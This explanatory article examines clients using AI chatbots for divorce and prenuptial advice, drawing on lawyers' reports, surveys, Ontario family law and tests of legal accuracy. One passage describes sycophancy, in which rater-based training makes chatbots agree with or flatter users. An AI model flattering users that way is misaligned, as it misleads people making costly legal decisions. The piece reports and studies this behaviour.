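# The use of AI chatbots for divorce advice, and family lawyers' response

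## The November 2026 reports and how a divorce case works

A chatbot is a general AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and drafts text in conversation. People who are separating or about to marry now ask chatbots about family law, which covers marriage, separation, property division, support and the care of children. They ask who keeps the house, what a parent will have to pay, or whether a contract is fair. Many then take the answers to a lawyer. In November 2026, press reports in several countries described family lawyers losing patience with the results.

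One of those lawyers, Steven Benmor of Toronto, received a 13-part, chatbot-written list of revisions to a prenuptial agreement. A prenuptial agreement, which Ontario law calls a marriage contract, is a contract that a couple makes before marriage on property and support if the marriage ends. Clients are therefore using chatbots for more than the divorces in the headlines. The English law firm Ellis Jones had already seen enough of this to publish a warning about family agreements drafted by ChatGPT, including nuptial agreements. *Why AI cannot replace a family lawyer* argues that a lawyer advises on the effects and risks of the terms as well as putting them into formal wording. On that view, a lawyer has to check each of the 13 changes against the rest of the contract, and the client pays for the checking.

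Benmor runs a family law firm and also works as a mediator, who helps couples negotiate, and as an arbitrator, whom couples can hire to decide a dispute privately. He wrote in a post that AI had shown promise in assisting mediators and arbitrators, and called its integration into their work a sensitive topic.

### Where the coverage came from

Most of the November coverage goes back to a single article, which the Wall Street Journal published at the start of the month. By November 3, Stenlund (2026) had relayed its main findings in the Swedish article *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* ("AI is used to give advice in divorces"), including a survey of 133 lawyers at one American family law firm. On the same day in Israel, Maariv's *הבינה המלאכותית השתלטה על הגירושים* ("Artificial intelligence took over the divorce") described a Florida man who had filed at least 145 motions in his own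 case, which Stenlund's article also mentions. The English, Swedish and Hebrew reports therefore largely repeat the same findings.

Many lawyers had independently made the same complaint before that article. A year earlier, *Millennials and Gen Z Are Using ChatGPT for Legal Advice* (Malinsky, 2025) quoted the American divorce lawyer Jackie Combs, who said the legal analyses her younger clients sent her from ChatGPT were "not always accurate". In April 2026, the family lawyer Debra Schoenberg told colleagues in *I, Attorney* (Schoenberg, 2026) that clients needed to hear that AI could hurt their case. In July, Bassett (2026) made a milder version of the argument to British financial advisers in *Why advisers must warn divorcing clients about AI-generated assumptions*, acknowledging that AI can be a useful place to start.

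More reports appeared in the weeks after the Journal's article. In Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce*, the Ontario family lawyer Russell Alexander warned that automated demands could overwhelm separating spouses and raise their fees. Two days later, the Israeli lawyer Roi Halfon (2026) warned in *AI במקום עו"ד?* ("AI instead of a lawyer?") that a chatbot can produce a divorce agreement or a will that looks professional but contains an expensive mistake. The problem is not limited to family law. In *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, Robert (2026) summarized a Law.com report on a firm in Ohio and an employment lawyer in Ontario, who both now discuss AI with new clients at the outset and cover it in their engagement letters.

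It is safe to believe that clients in several countries bring chatbot output to their lawyers, because lawyers with no connection to one another have reported it for at least a year. It is harder to tell whether the output does harm, because nearly all of these lawyers sell the service that the chatbot might replace. Some of the pieces are close to advertising, since Ellis Jones published its warning on its own website and Combs's firm reposted part of the interview on its site.

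The lawyers also disagree with one another more than the headlines suggest. In an August survey of AI in American family practice, Stashenko (2026) reported that Damian Turco called its impact overwhelmingly positive, while Bettina Hindin was warning clients about unrealistic expectations. In *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce* (Washingtonian, December 2025), Sanford Ain is content for clients to read up with ChatGPT before they call, but Cheryl New would tell a client "in a New York minute" to stop using AI tools.

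### What a divorce decides

The order that ends the marriage is usually the easy part of a divorce case. Lawyers work mainly on dividing the property, settling support (regular payments to a former spouse, which Americans often call alimony, or for a child) and arranging the care of the children.

Property rules vary a great deal from place to place. In England a judge aims at a fair result and weighs a list of factors that includes each spouse's needs, resources and contributions. Most American states direct the judge to divide marital property equitably, which need not mean equally. A minority, California among them, treat what either spouse earned during the marriage as belonging to both. Ontario uses arithmetic. Each spouse works out a "net family property": what they own at separation, minus their debts, minus the net value of what they brought into the marriage, with exclusions for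 things like inheritances received along the way. The spouse with the larger figure then pays half the difference:

payment = (larger net family property − smaller net family property) ÷ 2

Suppose one spouse has $700,000 at separation and owned a mortgage-free house worth $300,000 on the wedding day. The other has $100,000 and brought nothing into the marriage. Subtracting the house leaves $400,000 against $100,000, so the payment is half the difference, or $150,000. But Ontario doesn't allow that deduction if the house is still the family home when the couple separates. In that case the comparison is $700,000 against $100,000, and the payment doubles to $300,000. A marriage contract can change that outcome, which is one reason people sign them. Because a single clause about the house could shift $150,000 in this example, a lawyer cannot approve an edit to the contract without checking it.

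Child support follows a formula more closely in most places. Canadian courts, for instance, start from published tables that give an amount based on the paying parent's income and the number of children, and adjust it when the children split their time between two homes. Support for a former spouse is more discretionary. A judge considers how long the marriage lasted, what each person earns, and who gave up paid work to raise the children. Canada also has guidelines for spousal support, but they are advisory and give a range of amounts.

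A court decides arrangements for children based on the children's best interests, and the parents' agreement does not bind it. An Ontario marriage contract cannot settle in advance who will make decisions for a child or when each parent will have the child.

Much of this depends on judicial discretion, a judge's freedom to weigh circumstances where the law lists factors to consider but doesn't fix the answer. Two judges could hear the same evidence and set different amounts of spousal support without either making an error. This discretion is behind Bassett's warning that family law outcomes are rarely clear-cut. An honest answer to "what will I get?", from a lawyer or a chatbot, is usually a range with conditions, which may not satisfy a client who wants a number.

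### From separation to judgment

A case begins with separation. The date matters because Ontario, for example, values property as of that day. The couple needs temporary arrangements almost at once for who stays in the home, who pays the mortgage, and where the children sleep on weekdays.

The next step is financial disclosure, in which each spouse must reveal their income, property and debts to the other. Each typically completes a sworn form and supports it with tax returns, bank statements and valuations of assets such as pensions or a business. This is tedious and accounts for a lot of the cost of a case, but the calculations in the previous paragraphs will be wrong if any of the figures they depend on are missing. An Ontario judge can set aside an agreement because one spouse failed to disclose significant assets or debts. The same rule covers marriage contracts, so an engaged couple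 must also disclose their finances to each other if they want their contract to hold.

Once the spouses have shared their financial figures, they negotiate through lawyers, with a mediator, or by themselves. If they agree, they sign a separation agreement or ask a judge to turn the terms into an order, and the court can grant the divorce without a hearing. In Canada, they usually have to live apart for a year first.

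If the spouses cannot agree, one files an application and the other answers it. In Ontario, a judge then holds a series of conferences with the two sides, largely to push them toward settlement. Either side can also bring motions, which are requests for an order on a particular issue before trial. Only the issues still in dispute go to trial and judgment. A property division is normally final, but either parent can go back to court over support or parenting time if circumstances change enough.

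Most cases never reach trial, mainly because of the cost. Family lawyers generally bill by the hour, drawing on a deposit that the client pays up front. An hour spent reading a client's emails costs the same as an hour spent drafting a court document. Sean Schmergel, one of the lawyers in the Washingtonian article, has helped clients write messages to their spouses and says that gets expensive at a lawyer's rate. A contested trial costs many times more.

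The cost of a trial gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose both lawyers expect a judge to award the wife about $120,000, and a trial would cost each side $40,000 in fees that neither can recover. Going to trial would cost the husband $160,000 and leave the wife with $80,000. Any settlement between $80,000 and $160,000 would leave both better off than a trial, so they have a lot of room to negotiate.

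Now suppose the wife becomes convinced that the judge will award her $220,000. She expects a trial to net her $180,000, so she refuses anything less. The husband will not pay more than $160,000. No settlement is now acceptable to both, so they go to court, although only her forecast has changed.

This is the most serious way a bad chatbot answer could do damage before any document reaches a judge, and lawyers do describe the first half of it. Patrick McEuen, who directs operations at the Ohio firm in Robert's summary, said that some clients announce the outcome they expect based on AI advice, even when it contradicts the firm's. Hindin also warned about unrealistic expectations. Neither gave a figure. A spouse with a wild demand might also learn from a chatbot that no court would grant it, which would bring the two sides closer. Ain finds that clients who have asked a chatbot arrive "considerably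 more educated" than clients used to. Nobody in these articles has measured which effect is larger.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program containing billions of numbers that a company has adjusted by training it on an enormous quantity of text. Training first rewards the model for predicting real text, and later for replies that score well with human or automated raters. Given some words, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This loop does not itself compare a finished sentence with the law. A statement about support appears because it is a likely continuation of the conversation. Likely statements are often true, since much of the training text was true, but the model produces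 false ones by the same procedure, and they read just as well. Such false content is usually called hallucination. Court citations are the clearest example, because their rigid form (two surnames, a year, and an abbreviation for the court) makes it easy to generate a perfect-looking one for a case that never existed.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and work through intermediate steps, and both reduce mistakes. The model still composes its reply through the same basic loop, though, and may misread a good source or apply the wrong province's rule. It also has only the facts about the case that the user typed in.

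As a side effect, the rating stage can cause sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and training can pick up that preference. Groeneveld (2026), in *Family lawyers*, warned Canadian practitioners about this, giving the example of a client who asks ChatGPT whether sending a certain text to an ex was right. Groeneveld supposed that the other parent was probably asking ChatGPT too.

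### Why people ask one

Money is the obvious motive for asking a chatbot, because divorce strains a household's finances just as the legal bills start. One explanation Stenlund gives for the trend is that a lawyer can be expensive and slow to engage, while a chatbot replies at once, even in the middle of the night. Night-time replies matter more in a divorce than they would with a tax question, because people lie awake worrying about custody.

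Much of what clients ask chatbots is quite basic. An undated article on the site of the legal directory Chambers says clients look up terminology, procedural steps and timelines. Ain's clients want to know the grounds for divorce and the factors that decide custody, property and alimony. A lawyer would charge to explain this, and the information is public. *Lawyers warned* (Taylor, 2026), which was not specifically about family law, described the same habit among Australians, who use AI to understand a legal problem and prepare for advice before they see anyone.

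Some people use chatbots for help with tone. Jill Seiferth, another Washington-area lawyer, sees clients run messages through ChatGPT before sending them to a spouse, to avoid inflaming the conflict. She thinks the messages have improved.

People probably also turn to chatbots for a reason that has little to do with price. Calling a divorce lawyer feels like a decision, and someone unsure whether the marriage is over may want to talk first without committing to anything. People have long taken these questions to friends and relatives, and still do. Seiferth compares the chatbot to a brother or neighbor who has his own divorce story, because each new opinion gives clients something else to react to, until they begin to doubt decisions they had already made. Ain's clients have given ChatGPT their bank balance and a list of their properties and asked what a good settlement would be. Ain says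 it does answer, but not the way a lawyer who can empathize with the client and the family would.

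## How many people ask chatbots about divorce

Clients who ask ChatGPT what a good settlement would be, as Ain's did, take a bigger risk than clients who ask it what alimony means, but most surveys count both as using AI for a legal problem. Survey percentages are easier to interpret if the survey separates four uses: learning terms and procedure, drafting messages or documents, asking what outcome to expect, and deciding what to do.

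### Four uses

The most direct evidence of what people type into chatbots comes from the UK, where the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab asked people to share their real conversations, and 77 did. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* covers every kind of civil dispute, not only family law. Many of the requests were for plain explanations. One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

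Drafting was also among the most frequent uses. People asked chatbots to make their own text stronger or friendlier, or to write the whole letter. In a divorce, an obvious use is drafting messages to the other spouse. Seiferth thought such messages had improved, but *AI in family law*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that British lawyers have seen AI drafts strip out emotion and inflame the dispute.

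Lawyers complain more about predictions. A solicitor writing in Today's Family Lawyer describes clients who quote ChatGPT on their rights and likely outcomes without understanding how judges' discretion affects them. Some also use AI to second-guess advice they have already paid for.

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) gives the clearest example of someone using a chatbot to decide what to do. The user told the chatbot to act as a "senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor" and asked for tactical advice. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (2026), Davies, a criminal defense lawyer in Kansas, is happy for a chatbot to explain a term but considers it dangerous to rely on its first answer to choose the next step.

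In practice, the ways people use chatbots for divorce overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot what a clause in a spouse's offer means may reject the offer soon afterwards. Surveys could still ask about each use separately, but hardly any do.

### What Cordell & Cordell's lawyers have seen

The survey of 133 lawyers that Stenlund relayed comes from Cordell & Cordell, which bills itself as America's largest family law firm. The firm surveyed its own attorneys online over 20 days ending on April 6, 2026, and published the results in May in *Five Ways AI, Social Media and Crypto, are Dramatically Changing Family Law* (2026). Eighty percent said clients had sent them AI-generated "correspondence, draft pleadings, or strategic suggestions." (Pleadings are the documents in which each side sets out its case to the court.) The figure therefore combines the use of AI for drafting with its use for deciding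 what to do.

The firm also reported how often lawyers received AI material from clients. Five percent received it very frequently, 13% frequently, 30% occasionally and 32% rarely. The 80% total therefore consists mostly of lawyers who received it only occasionally or rarely, and fewer than one in five of all the lawyers received it frequently or more.

Press accounts said these lawyers suspected that clients had used AI. The firm's report states as fact that AI generated the clients' material. It uses "suspect" only for a separate result, that 59.4% of the lawyers had received documents from the opposing party or that party's lawyer that they suspected were AI-made. The confusion may have come from the firm's press release for the survey, Cordell & Cordell's *National Law Firm Study Shows Major Shifts in Legal Space* (2026), which opens by claiming that 80% of legal documents and correspondence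 "are suspected" to be AI-generated. Further down, the release correctly gives the figure as 80% of attorneys.

The choice of word matters because lawyers know a client used ChatGPT if the client admits it, but if they only suspect it, the 80% figure is no more reliable than their ability to recognize AI text. In the firm's survey, 84% were confident that they could recognize it, but the firm did not test them. A lawyer may blame a chatbot for a stiff letter that the client wrote alone, or miss a chatbot's draft that the client reworded, so the figure could be too high or too low. The claim is more believable for clients than for the other side, since a lawyer can ask a client. But the firm did not publish its questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the lawyers were reporting what they knew or what they suspected.

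With either word, the 80% is the share of lawyers who have seen such material at least once. The share of clients who send it could be far smaller. Suppose a lawyer has had 40 clients since chatbots became popular, and each client had the same chance p of sending something AI-made, independently of the others. The chance that the lawyer has seen it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^40

This reaches 80% when p is about 4%, or less than 2% for a lawyer with 100 clients. The true share is probably higher, because nearly half of the lawyers saw AI material at least occasionally. Clients who consult a chatbot privately and never mention it are also missed, which makes the estimate too low.

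The surveyed lawyers all work for Cordell & Cordell, which advertises itself as a partner for fathers. JUSTICE found that chatbot users in its British sample were more likely than non-users to be male. If that holds in America, the firm's lawyers may see more AI material than most. The firm also has a commercial interest in people hiring lawyers. It calls relying solely on AI for a family law case "exceptionally dangerous", but a survey of what lawyers receive cannot support that conclusion.

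### American surveys of the public

Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, has published the most widely quoted figures on the public's use of AI for legal questions. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that 24% of US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. It also found that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. The public summary doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the exact questions. A "legal question" could be about a parking ticket or a lease, so the 24% doesn't measure how many people asked about divorce.

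Clio's earlier marketing is a good reason to check what each percentage includes. Clio advertised its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) to lawyers by saying that 50% of their future clients "have already asked AI" for legal help. A year later, the figure for people who had asked was 24%, and it seems unlikely that half of the users had stopped. *Many legal clients have asked artificial intelligence legal questions* (So, 2025) described the 2025 result as covering people who had asked AI or would consider asking it, so the advertisement probably combined the two groups. Combining them in 2026 would give 64%.

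The law firm Kolmogorov Law ran a similar survey of 1,000 US adults through the polling company Pollfish on January 29, 2026. Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026), which the firm produced, reports that 42% would use AI before contacting a lawyer. That is close to Clio's 46%, which makes both figures slightly more credible. The firm also partly distinguished between uses, finding that 42% trusted AI to help them prepare questions for a lawyer, while 24% trusted it with no legal task. Even among Gen Z respondents, only 31% would rely solely on free AI advice for a simple legal issue.

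In that survey, about 29% of people in households earning under $50,000 rejected AI for any legal task, compared with 8% of those earning $150,000 or more. One would expect the reverse if people turned to chatbots mainly because they could not afford a lawyer. Kolmogorov Law suggests that richer people can absorb a mistake more easily, which seems plausible, but the firm did not test this.

The surveys that ask specifically about divorce are the hardest to check. *Experts Warn Against Using AI for Divorce Guidance in Michigan*, a story from the local radio station WLEN, reported that over half of the people surveyed in Michigan "would consider using AI" for guidance during a divorce. In New York, 98.1 The Hawk reported that 55% would think about it. Neither station gave the survey's sponsor, sample size or question wording. The two stories make the same points in nearly the same order, so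 both probably come from one press release with the state's name changed. The New York story also opened by claiming that more people there are starting to use AI for big life decisions, but a question about what people would consider cannot show that.

Other surveys have found much lower numbers for divorce. Robin AI, which sells AI for legal work, commissioned a survey of more than 4,100 people in the US and UK. Only 17% would be comfortable using AI to assist with divorce proceedings, compared with 47% for writing a will and 49% for reviewing a rental agreement (Today's Family Lawyer, n.d., *Few trust AI to handle divorces, survey reveals*). In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the legal research company LexisNexis (2023) found that 19% of its respondents would use generative AI to file for divorce.

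Most of the gap between 17% and 55% probably comes from the wording. A contented spouse can say they would consider something without giving it any thought, but it takes much more to be comfortable with AI in one's own divorce proceedings. Attitudes may also have shifted between the surveys, but the size of any shift is unknown without dates for three of the four.

### British and Australian evidence

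JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab ran the most useful of these surveys, because they asked what people had actually done. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they questioned 3,287 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of that group (16.3%) said they had used an AI chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it.

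Neither organization sells legal services or software. The true share may still be lower, because people who fill in online surveys for money are presumably more comfortable with computers than the average person. Among people with a legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Most divorcing couples are between those ages.

The British 16% and Clio's 24% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Clio's figure is a share of all adults. On the same basis, the 233 chatbot users in the British survey are about 7% of its sample. Some of the difference between 7% and 24% must be due to the questions, since Clio counted any legal question at any time, including idle curiosity, while JUSTICE counted only help with a recent dispute.

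JUSTICE did not publish a separate figure for divorce, and its sample was probably too small to give a precise one. If a tenth of the disputes concerned family law, that would be about 143 people, 23 of whom would have used a chatbot at the overall rate. Random variation alone could then put the result anywhere from roughly 10% to 22%.

Only 6% of the British chatbot users had relied on AI alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%), but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or to a legal helpline. This could be because chatbots keep some people away from solicitors, or because people who cannot afford a solicitor try everything else.

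Other British evidence is thinner. Access Legal, another seller of legal software, surveyed 1,000 people who had recently used a solicitor for conveyancing, a will, a family matter or an injury claim. Legal Futures' *Half of clients think AI can replace solicitors* reported that 36% thought AI could replace a solicitor for routine matters, and a further 14% thought it could do more than that. These figures measure opinions about AI rather than use of it, and only among people who had hired a solicitor. On family cases, *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) summarized a report that Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the courts service, wrote for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body. Byrom reports only "emerging evidence" that litigants use chatbots for advice and to prepare documents.

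In Australia, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates lawyers in the state of Victoria, invited all of them to answer a census between March 12 and April 24, 2026 (*Take part in the 2026 Lawyer Census*, 2026). Two thirds of respondents who deal with clients had seen AI change how clients behave. Almost half had met clients with inaccurate information, four in ten had received AI-generated documents that needed correcting, and 37% had had their advice challenged because of a chatbot's answer. Only one in ten found that clients arrived better informed, a much more negative result than Ain's. Family law was among the most affected areas.

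A regulator has less reason than a law firm to exaggerate the problem, but these results reached the trade press through a sponsored Lawyers Weekly article, *Your AI-armed client isn’t the problem. How we respond might be* (2026), by Shelley Burger, who runs the legal AI company LawY. Burger discloses that interest and argues for tools that challenge the user. The census was voluntary despite its name, so lawyers annoyed by chatbots may have been more likely to answer. This bias is probably modest, since the questionnaire also covered wellbeing, working conditions and workplace behavior. As with Cordell & Cordell, the percentages are shares of lawyers who had encountered something, and give little indication of how many clients were responsible.

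### From asking to acting

No survey yet measures the share of divorcing people who act on a chatbot's answer, and none of those described here started with a sample of divorcing people. Surveys of the public mix divorce with every other legal problem or ask people to imagine one, and surveys of lawyers miss people who don't hire one. Counts of court decisions that mention AI errors include only the mistakes that someone noticed and a judge wrote about.

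The Victorian figure for challenged advice comes closest to showing how many people act on a chatbot's answer, but it does not measure this directly. It would include a client who brings up ChatGPT's view of the house, hears why it is wrong and follows the lawyer's advice, but not one who acts on the chatbot's answer by turning down a fair offer and never mentions it to the lawyer.

Family courts could help fill the gap, because every divorce leaves a court record and researchers could draw a sample from those records. The researchers would then need to ask people in which of the four ways they had used a chatbot, and whether they had signed, refused or filed anything as a result. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews with its participants to begin to explore whether people act on chatbots' answers and how that affects their disputes.

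## Errors of law in chatbot answers

An error of law is a false statement about what the law is. A chatbot makes one if it tells an Ontario client that each spouse automatically owns half of the family home. If it states the rule correctly but gets the payment one spouse owes the other wrong because the client never mentioned a second mortgage, the mistake is about the facts.

*AI and Divorce*, a 2026 article by the American law firm Lasher, warns that a chatbot's answers and citations can be fictional, out of date, plainly wrong, or inapplicable in the client's state or county. The list should also include misdescriptions of real cases.

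### Invented, misdescribed and outdated law

Invented cases get the most attention, mainly because people have cited them in court filings. They are also the easiest errors to catch, since anyone who looks for the case won't find it. A false description of a real case is harder to detect. Davies points out that a client may find the case on a court's website and feel reassured, when only a close reading would show that the judge said something else.

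Chatbots also seem to misdescribe real sources far more often than they invent them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access and graded 5,140 of their citations to numbered legal sources. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a source that did not exist. A reader who checked only whether each source existed would have caught about one bad citation in 30. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An AI system did the grading, but a human legal team agreed with its verdicts on bad citations in 91% of the cases the team checked.

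Chatbots can repeat outdated rules because old legal texts remain online, and in training data, after the law changes. For example, the Government of Ontario's website still offers the version of the *Family Law Act* (1990) that applied from December 2009 to February 2010. That version lacks section 56.1, which since 2012 has restricted how a couple's contract may divide a pension. The page is clearly labelled as historical, but a chatbot that relied on it could draft a pension clause that the law no longer allows.

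It is unclear how often chatbots rely on outdated law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law built on dated versions of statutes, found that the version a model was given had only a modest effect on its score. Giving a model any legal text mattered more, but added only 0.8 to 2.4 points.

### The right rule from the wrong place

A chatbot can also state a rule accurately but apply it to someone who lives under a different one. This error is especially likely in family law because states and provinces write so much of it. In Canada, Parliament legislates on divorce, but each province has its own rules for dividing property. Davies describes the same problem in criminal law, where a chatbot might offer a Tennessee ruling to a client facing a charge in Kansas. The lawyer then has to work out whether Kansas courts follow the same rule.

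In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured which country's rules a model uses when the user doesn't name a country. They gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese and under three sets of instructions. A human annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by country.

With English prompts and no added instructions, the four American-made models used US rules in 29% of their answers, compared several countries in 35%, and gave only general principles in another 35%. Only 0.8% of answers used the rules of a single country other than the US or China, a group that would include Canada. When told to give only one answer, the models used US rules 70% of the time. A client who demands a yes or no is making a similar request and might well get a similar result.

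These percentages do not carry over directly to divorce. None of the prompts concerned family law, and people with a real problem usually write more than a short phrase, so they may reveal where they live. A chatbot app may also have access to the user's location. But the word "prenup", for which Ontario's statute uses "marriage contract", could push an answer towards American law. Wang and Suresh suggest that English legal terms often appear alongside American institutions in training text.

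Naming the state or province in the question probably helps a great deal, but the model must also have accurate information about that place's law. Existing tests underrepresent Canadian law, and *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) helps fill the gap with 532 expert-checked questions. Even specialized tools have trouble with many jurisdictions at once. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared three research systems on questions about unemployment law in all 50 American states. The best, STARA, reached 83% accuracy, while the commercial products Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI did poorly on many core questions. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent mistakes against the state codes, many turned out to be correct, apparently because human experts had missed some of the provisions. The corrections raised STARA's score to 92%.

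The law that applies may also come from somewhere other than where the client lives. If a couple signed a prenuptial agreement in New York and later moved to Toronto, an Ontario court would generally judge the agreement by its "proper law" under section 58 of Ontario's current Family Law Act. This is broadly the law the couple chose or the law most closely connected with the agreement, so probably New York's. But the court could still set the agreement aside on Ontario's grounds, and it would not enforce a clause about parenting time. A chatbot that applied Ontario law to everything because the user was in Toronto would get part of this wrong.

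### A hypothetical clause about the family home

A Toronto homeowner who is about to marry might ask a chatbot for a prenuptial clause in which the future spouse gives up any right to stay in the house after a separation. Such a clause may well be valid in much of the US, where about half of the states have adopted versions of a uniform act that lets engaged couples agree on the right to use property. A chatbot could write a competent American clause in seconds.

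Ontario's Act appears just as broad. Section 52 lets two people who are married or intend to marry agree on their rights and obligations during the marriage, on separation or on death. They can agree on the ownership and division of property, support, their children's education and moral training, and "any other matter in the settlement of their affairs", but not on parenting arrangements.

However, under subsection 52(2), a provision "purporting to limit a spouse's rights under Part II (Matrimonial Home) is unenforceable." Part II contains the right that the client wants the other spouse to give up. The Sage Law Group's *Divorce and Your Matrimonial Home in Ontario* explains that section 19(1) gives both spouses an equal right to possession of the home, even if only one owns it. Neither can evict the other without a court order. A client who trusted the clause and changed the locks after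 separating would violate the other spouse's rights.

The rest of the contract can survive, because subsection 52(2) makes only the offending provision unenforceable. The client can also still protect the money at stake, which was $150,000 in the earlier example, because section 52 allows the couple to agree on how to divide the value of the house.

The couple can agree on who stays in the house once they have separated. The bar in subsection 52(2) applies to marriage contracts, and section 54, which governs separation agreements, has no equivalent. Section 53, on agreements between unmarried couples who live together, has no such bar either, but the Act treats their agreement as a marriage contract if they later marry.

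A chatbot that searched the web could miss this even if it found a good source. In Lerners' *The Matrimonial Home in a Divorce* (2026), republished by Mondaq, an Ontario family lawyer writes that only a valid domestic contract can change how the law treats the home. (A domestic contract is the Act's general term for marriage contracts, separation agreements and the like.) This is correct about dividing the home's value, the subject of that passage, but out of context it seems to say that spouses can sign away possession as well.

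Even if the client drops the clause, the rest of the chatbot's draft may be unenforceable under section 55, which requires the contract to be in writing and signed by both parties before a witness. The uniform American act requires signatures but no witness, so a draft based on an American template may have no place for a witness to sign. Section 55 also applies to amendments, so a couple who agree by email to a chatbot's revision of their signed contract have not made an enforceable change.

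Under section 56, a court may set aside the contract or any provision in it on three grounds: the failure of financial disclosure already mentioned, that a party "did not understand the nature or consequences" of the contract, or any reason under ordinary contract law, such as duress. A spouse who signed chatbot-written terms that nobody had explained could well argue the second ground. Subsection 56(7) prevents the couple from waiving these grounds by agreement. A court may also disregard child support terms that are unreasonable under the guidelines.

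The rule is short and public, so a current chatbot might well catch the problem with the client's clause, especially if the client mentions Ontario. But the rule is an exception to a broad permission, and chatbots are known to be weak on exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with chains of exceptions and found that they were highly accurate on simpler rules but made more errors as exceptions were added. The failure rate has been falling as developers release new versions.

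### Tests of current models

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of current chatbots on family law in Ontario, England or any American state. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) gave models a realistic divorce case under Czech law, but it tested for gender bias in how they would divide parenting time rather than legal accuracy.

Some lawyers, including Davies in December 2026, still cite a study in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies in which specialized legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The study tested systems from 2024, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

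The Colombian study is much more recent and is the most relevant to family law, the subject of 93 of its 1,042 questions. On multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9% and GPT-5.4 got 85.9%. The 15 models' average accuracy was between 71% and 81% in every area of law, including family law. The makers of the leading models have since released stronger ones.

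When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measured how closely an answer matched an expert's reference answer. A model could lose points for leaving out a fact or for adding a true one that the expert had not included, so the scores do not mean that the best model was wrong more than half the time. Human graders considered 41.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the AI grader had accepted only 8.8%. Both percentages include answers from weak models as well as strong ones.

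Asking a second chatbot may not help much. When several models missed the same multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, less than Gemini alone.

Researchers in other countries have also found that models do better on exams than on work that resembles a lawyer's. On Chinese law, *LexRubric* (2026) found that most strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultations. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers to simulated members of the public and found that models often failed to connect events with their legal consequences. In Poland, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 88.4% on knowledge questions when it could look up sources, but the models it tested averaged below 40% on substantive legal analysis.

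Current models nonetheless appear to answer general legal questions well. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models consistently passed India's public legal exams and often matched the top scorers on the objective papers, though none beat the best human at long written answers. Manrique and colleagues describe an American study in which sixteen law professors graded short answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the models' answers to those of their peers. Someone who asks a strong model what "equalization" means in Ontario will probably get a good explanation.

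A particular divorce is harder for two reasons. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and usually has one right answer, while a judge deciding on spousal support has discretion over the amount. The other reason is that a divorce or a marriage contract involves many legal points at once, and one error can be expensive. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of getting each of 13 contract revisions right, the number in the list that Benmor received. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are right is

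0.9^13 ≈ 0.25

or about one in four. At 99% accuracy per revision, the chance rises to 88%. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes a flawless list somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests. But a model that does very well on an exam could still produce a contract that a lawyer has to correct.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Most clients cannot check the law themselves, so they may judge an answer by how it reads, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In the Colombian study, how directly an answer addressed the question had almost no relationship to its correctness (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match).

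In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied how lay people respond to legal advice from chatbots and lawyers, in three experiments with 288 British residents. They wrote 18 short legal problems on traffic, planning and property law and collected an answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and from a specialist lawyer. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers of either kind and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

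Participants who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' answers 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new people found the same preference (7.08 against 6.82). Participants who knew the source rated ChatGPT's answers 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference that chance could explain.

In the third experiment, 110 people did only slightly better than guessing at telling lawyers' answers from chatbots'. Given one of each, they had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

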